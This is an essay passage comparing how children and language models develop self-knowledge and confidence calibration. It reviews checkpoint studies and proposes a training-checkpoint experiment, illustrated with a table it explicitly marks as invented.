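Lindsey inferred from the success of his most capable models that general intelligence helps introspection. That may be right, but he compared finished models, so he couldn't see whether a model becomes more introspective as it becomes more intelligent.

Psychologists have a milder version of this problem. If they compare second graders with fourth graders, the groups may differ in more than age, such as in how their teachers taught them. If they follow the same children over time, the children may improve because they have seen the test before. Bayard and colleagues therefore combined the methods. The children became better at judging their answers mostly through natural development, but their improvement in deciding which answers to withdraw seemed to come from familiarity with the task.

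Testing a checkpoint leaves it unchanged, so researchers can ask it thousands of questions and return to it a year later without practice affecting its answers. But few developers release checkpoints. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* warns that even with them, an apparent order of development may only reflect the order of the training text. For example, a model that saw most of its mathematics late in training would also learn to describe calculations late.

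The models that do come with checkpoints may never acquire the skill. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tracked how OLMo 2 and Pythia models did on the stories about David and Marta during pretraining. The Pythia models, trained on roughly a tenth as much text or less, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite its much longer training. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in pretraining. So neither size nor training time alone is equivalent to a child's age.

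Even the successful models needed far more language than a person hears or reads in a lifetime, while many children pass such tests at four or five. Like children, the 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to say where the wine was before it learned to say where David would look for it. But it had trouble saying who had first put the wine in the garage, even though it could often tell what David believed. A child who understood why David was wrong would presumably know that he had put it there.

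When a model seems to learn something also depends on how researchers test it. Rubin and colleagues asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered internally, and its accuracy rose from chance early in pretraining to 90% by the end, without any post-training. When they made the alteration at a slightly later layer of the same finished base model, it was right only 38% of the time. A related OLMo model could report that an alteration had happened at all only after preference training. The form of the question also matters for three-year-olds, so researchers can't give a single date for when either models or children gain self-knowledge.

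Age doesn't guarantee metacognitive skill in people, either. *Metacognitive Development* describes a long progression from a young child's first awareness of her own mind to complex abilities that many adults never master.

### Learning about oneself from other people

Executive function, episodic memory and conversation could all help children to report on themselves. Executive function includes holding information in mind and resisting the first response that occurs to you. A child needs it to say "I don't know" when a plausible toy has already come to mind. She needs episodic memory, the memory of particular events, to recall what she expected to find in the crayon box. A model instead learns through text prediction, preference training and rewards for correct solutions.

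Written reasoning may give models something like executive function, but a user can often switch it on or off between two questions, whereas a child's self-control grows over years. In Ackerman's game, models that had to act without reasoning first often told another player the answer when they should have kept quiet, and reasoning helped most by preventing this mistake. Without reasoning, models also did worse when they had to track more changes in who knew what, but not consistently worse when the story just contained more events. Ackerman takes this as a sign of something like a limited working memory.

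Training gives a model no obvious counterpart to episodic memory, since it doesn't leave a record of each lesson. It does offer a closer counterpart to conversation. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) propose that people learn explicit metacognition, the kind they can put into words, largely from one another. They contrast it with automatic monitoring, such as when skilled typists slow down very slightly after hitting a wrong key. Infants may inherit some automatic monitoring, but on this view they need help from other people to learn three further things.

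A child must first learn to tell her feelings apart, so that she doesn't mistake her fear of a bear for doubt about whether she saw one. Heyes and colleagues suggest that games such as peek-a-boo help, because the adult creates clear moments of certainty and uncertainty and names them. She must also learn what the feelings mean. People usually judge statements that are easy to process to be true, but they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood after experimenters showed them easy false statements and difficult true ones. Finally, she must learn to express her confidence so that others understand it. If "sure" means an 85% chance of being right to one person and 75% to another, they will misjudge each other's advice.

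The best evidence comes from teaching. Pupils judge their own learning more accurately after teachers show them how to question themselves and interpret difficulty. In one experiment, feedback on confidence in a perceptual task also made people's confidence more accurate in a memory task, although the Bern kindergarteners showed no transfer between tasks. Frith (2012) adds in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* that people detect sensory signals more accurately after discussing what they perceived, even if nobody tells them who was right.

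The proposal is less well supported for early childhood. It predicts that children whose parents talk more about confidence will become better at judging their own, but Heyes and colleagues cite no test of this. They base the prediction on similar findings about how children learn to understand other people. They also knew of no research on whether cultures differ in how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, as opposed to how confident they are overall.

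If Heyes and colleagues are right, children and models are more alike than they first seem, because both learn to talk about themselves from other people. But reading countless people say that they are sure mostly teaches a model how to express certainty, not which of its own states justify doing so. People who compare replies during preference training could correct it, but they normally see only the reply, whereas a parent can also see a child hesitate. Calibration training, which compares a model's stated confidence with its results, comes closer to what a good teacher does.

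*Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) reprints a 2023 study that tested 11 models and 73 children aged seven to ten on false belief, irony and who thinks what about whom. Several large models trained to follow instructions reached the children's average over all the tests, but no base model did. The researchers suggest that this training rewards cooperative communication, much as other people reward a growing child for it.

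The children were at a disadvantage, however, because they had to read from a screen and most had to type their answers. On a simple false-belief story, the seven- and eight-year-olds scored only 0.45 out of 1, partly because they also had to explain their answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues later found that training models to follow instructions helped with the hardest false-belief questions, those without the word "thinks", but that further training in reasoning made models worse at them. So rewards change how models answer questions about minds, but they don't always improve the answers, as conversation seems to do for children.

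### A fair test

*The microgenetic method* (1991) recommends studying a change as it happens by observing each child throughout the change, testing often relative to its speed, and analysing every trial. Siegler and Stern used this method to detect children using a shortcut they hadn't yet reported.

Atkinson and colleagues came closest to doing this with a model. They followed its choices and reports through training and checked whether the two had a shared cause. But they estimated each set of preferences from 16 choices and averaged 24 reports, so they couldn't compare choices with reports trial by trial. They also didn't test whether another model could have described the preferences equally well. Rubin and colleagues did compare two measures on the same trials, but one came from an outside classifier that read the model's activity, and the model may not use the same information when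 it answers.

A better test could use confidence, where the findings about children are clearest. Researchers would save a copy of a model every few hundred training steps and ask each copy the same factual questions, with the same worked examples to show the format. Each copy would answer every question in one conversation, choose whether to answer or decline in a second, and say how likely its answer was to be right in a third. The conversations would be separate so that the model could not infer its doubt from having declined.

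The invented results below show what a childlike pattern would look like. The middle columns give the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training steps | Declining separates right from wrong answers | Reports separate right from wrong answers | Average stated confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 20,000 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 88% |
| 40,000 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 65% |

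This model starts acting on its uncertainty before it can report that uncertainty, and its confidence in wrong answers falls last. If the researchers had saved only the first and last copies of the model, all three changes would seem to have happened together.

They would then need an outside predictor, such as the kind of near-twin suggested earlier for Llama. It would be trained on the same examples to predict when the first model would be right. The first model's reports would be evidence of privileged access only if they were more accurate than the predictor's.

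The researchers could check whether the model's reports are grounded by raising or lowering its internal confidence without changing the text, as Kumaran and colleagues did. If they are, the reported confidence should rise or fall with it. But, as with injected concepts, the change might only make certain words more likely. A safer test would have the model answer in an arbitrary code, such as "blue" for sure and "green" for unsure, and swap the colours between trials.

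Even a perfect match with the table would not explain why the model developed that way. The researchers could train another copy on the same text in a different order, to see whether it developed in the same sequence. They could also train a copy on text with most talk about being sure or unsure removed. If that copy learned to decline to answer at the usual time but learned to report its doubt late, it would have needed other people's words to describe a state it could already act on, as Heyes and colleagues believe children do.
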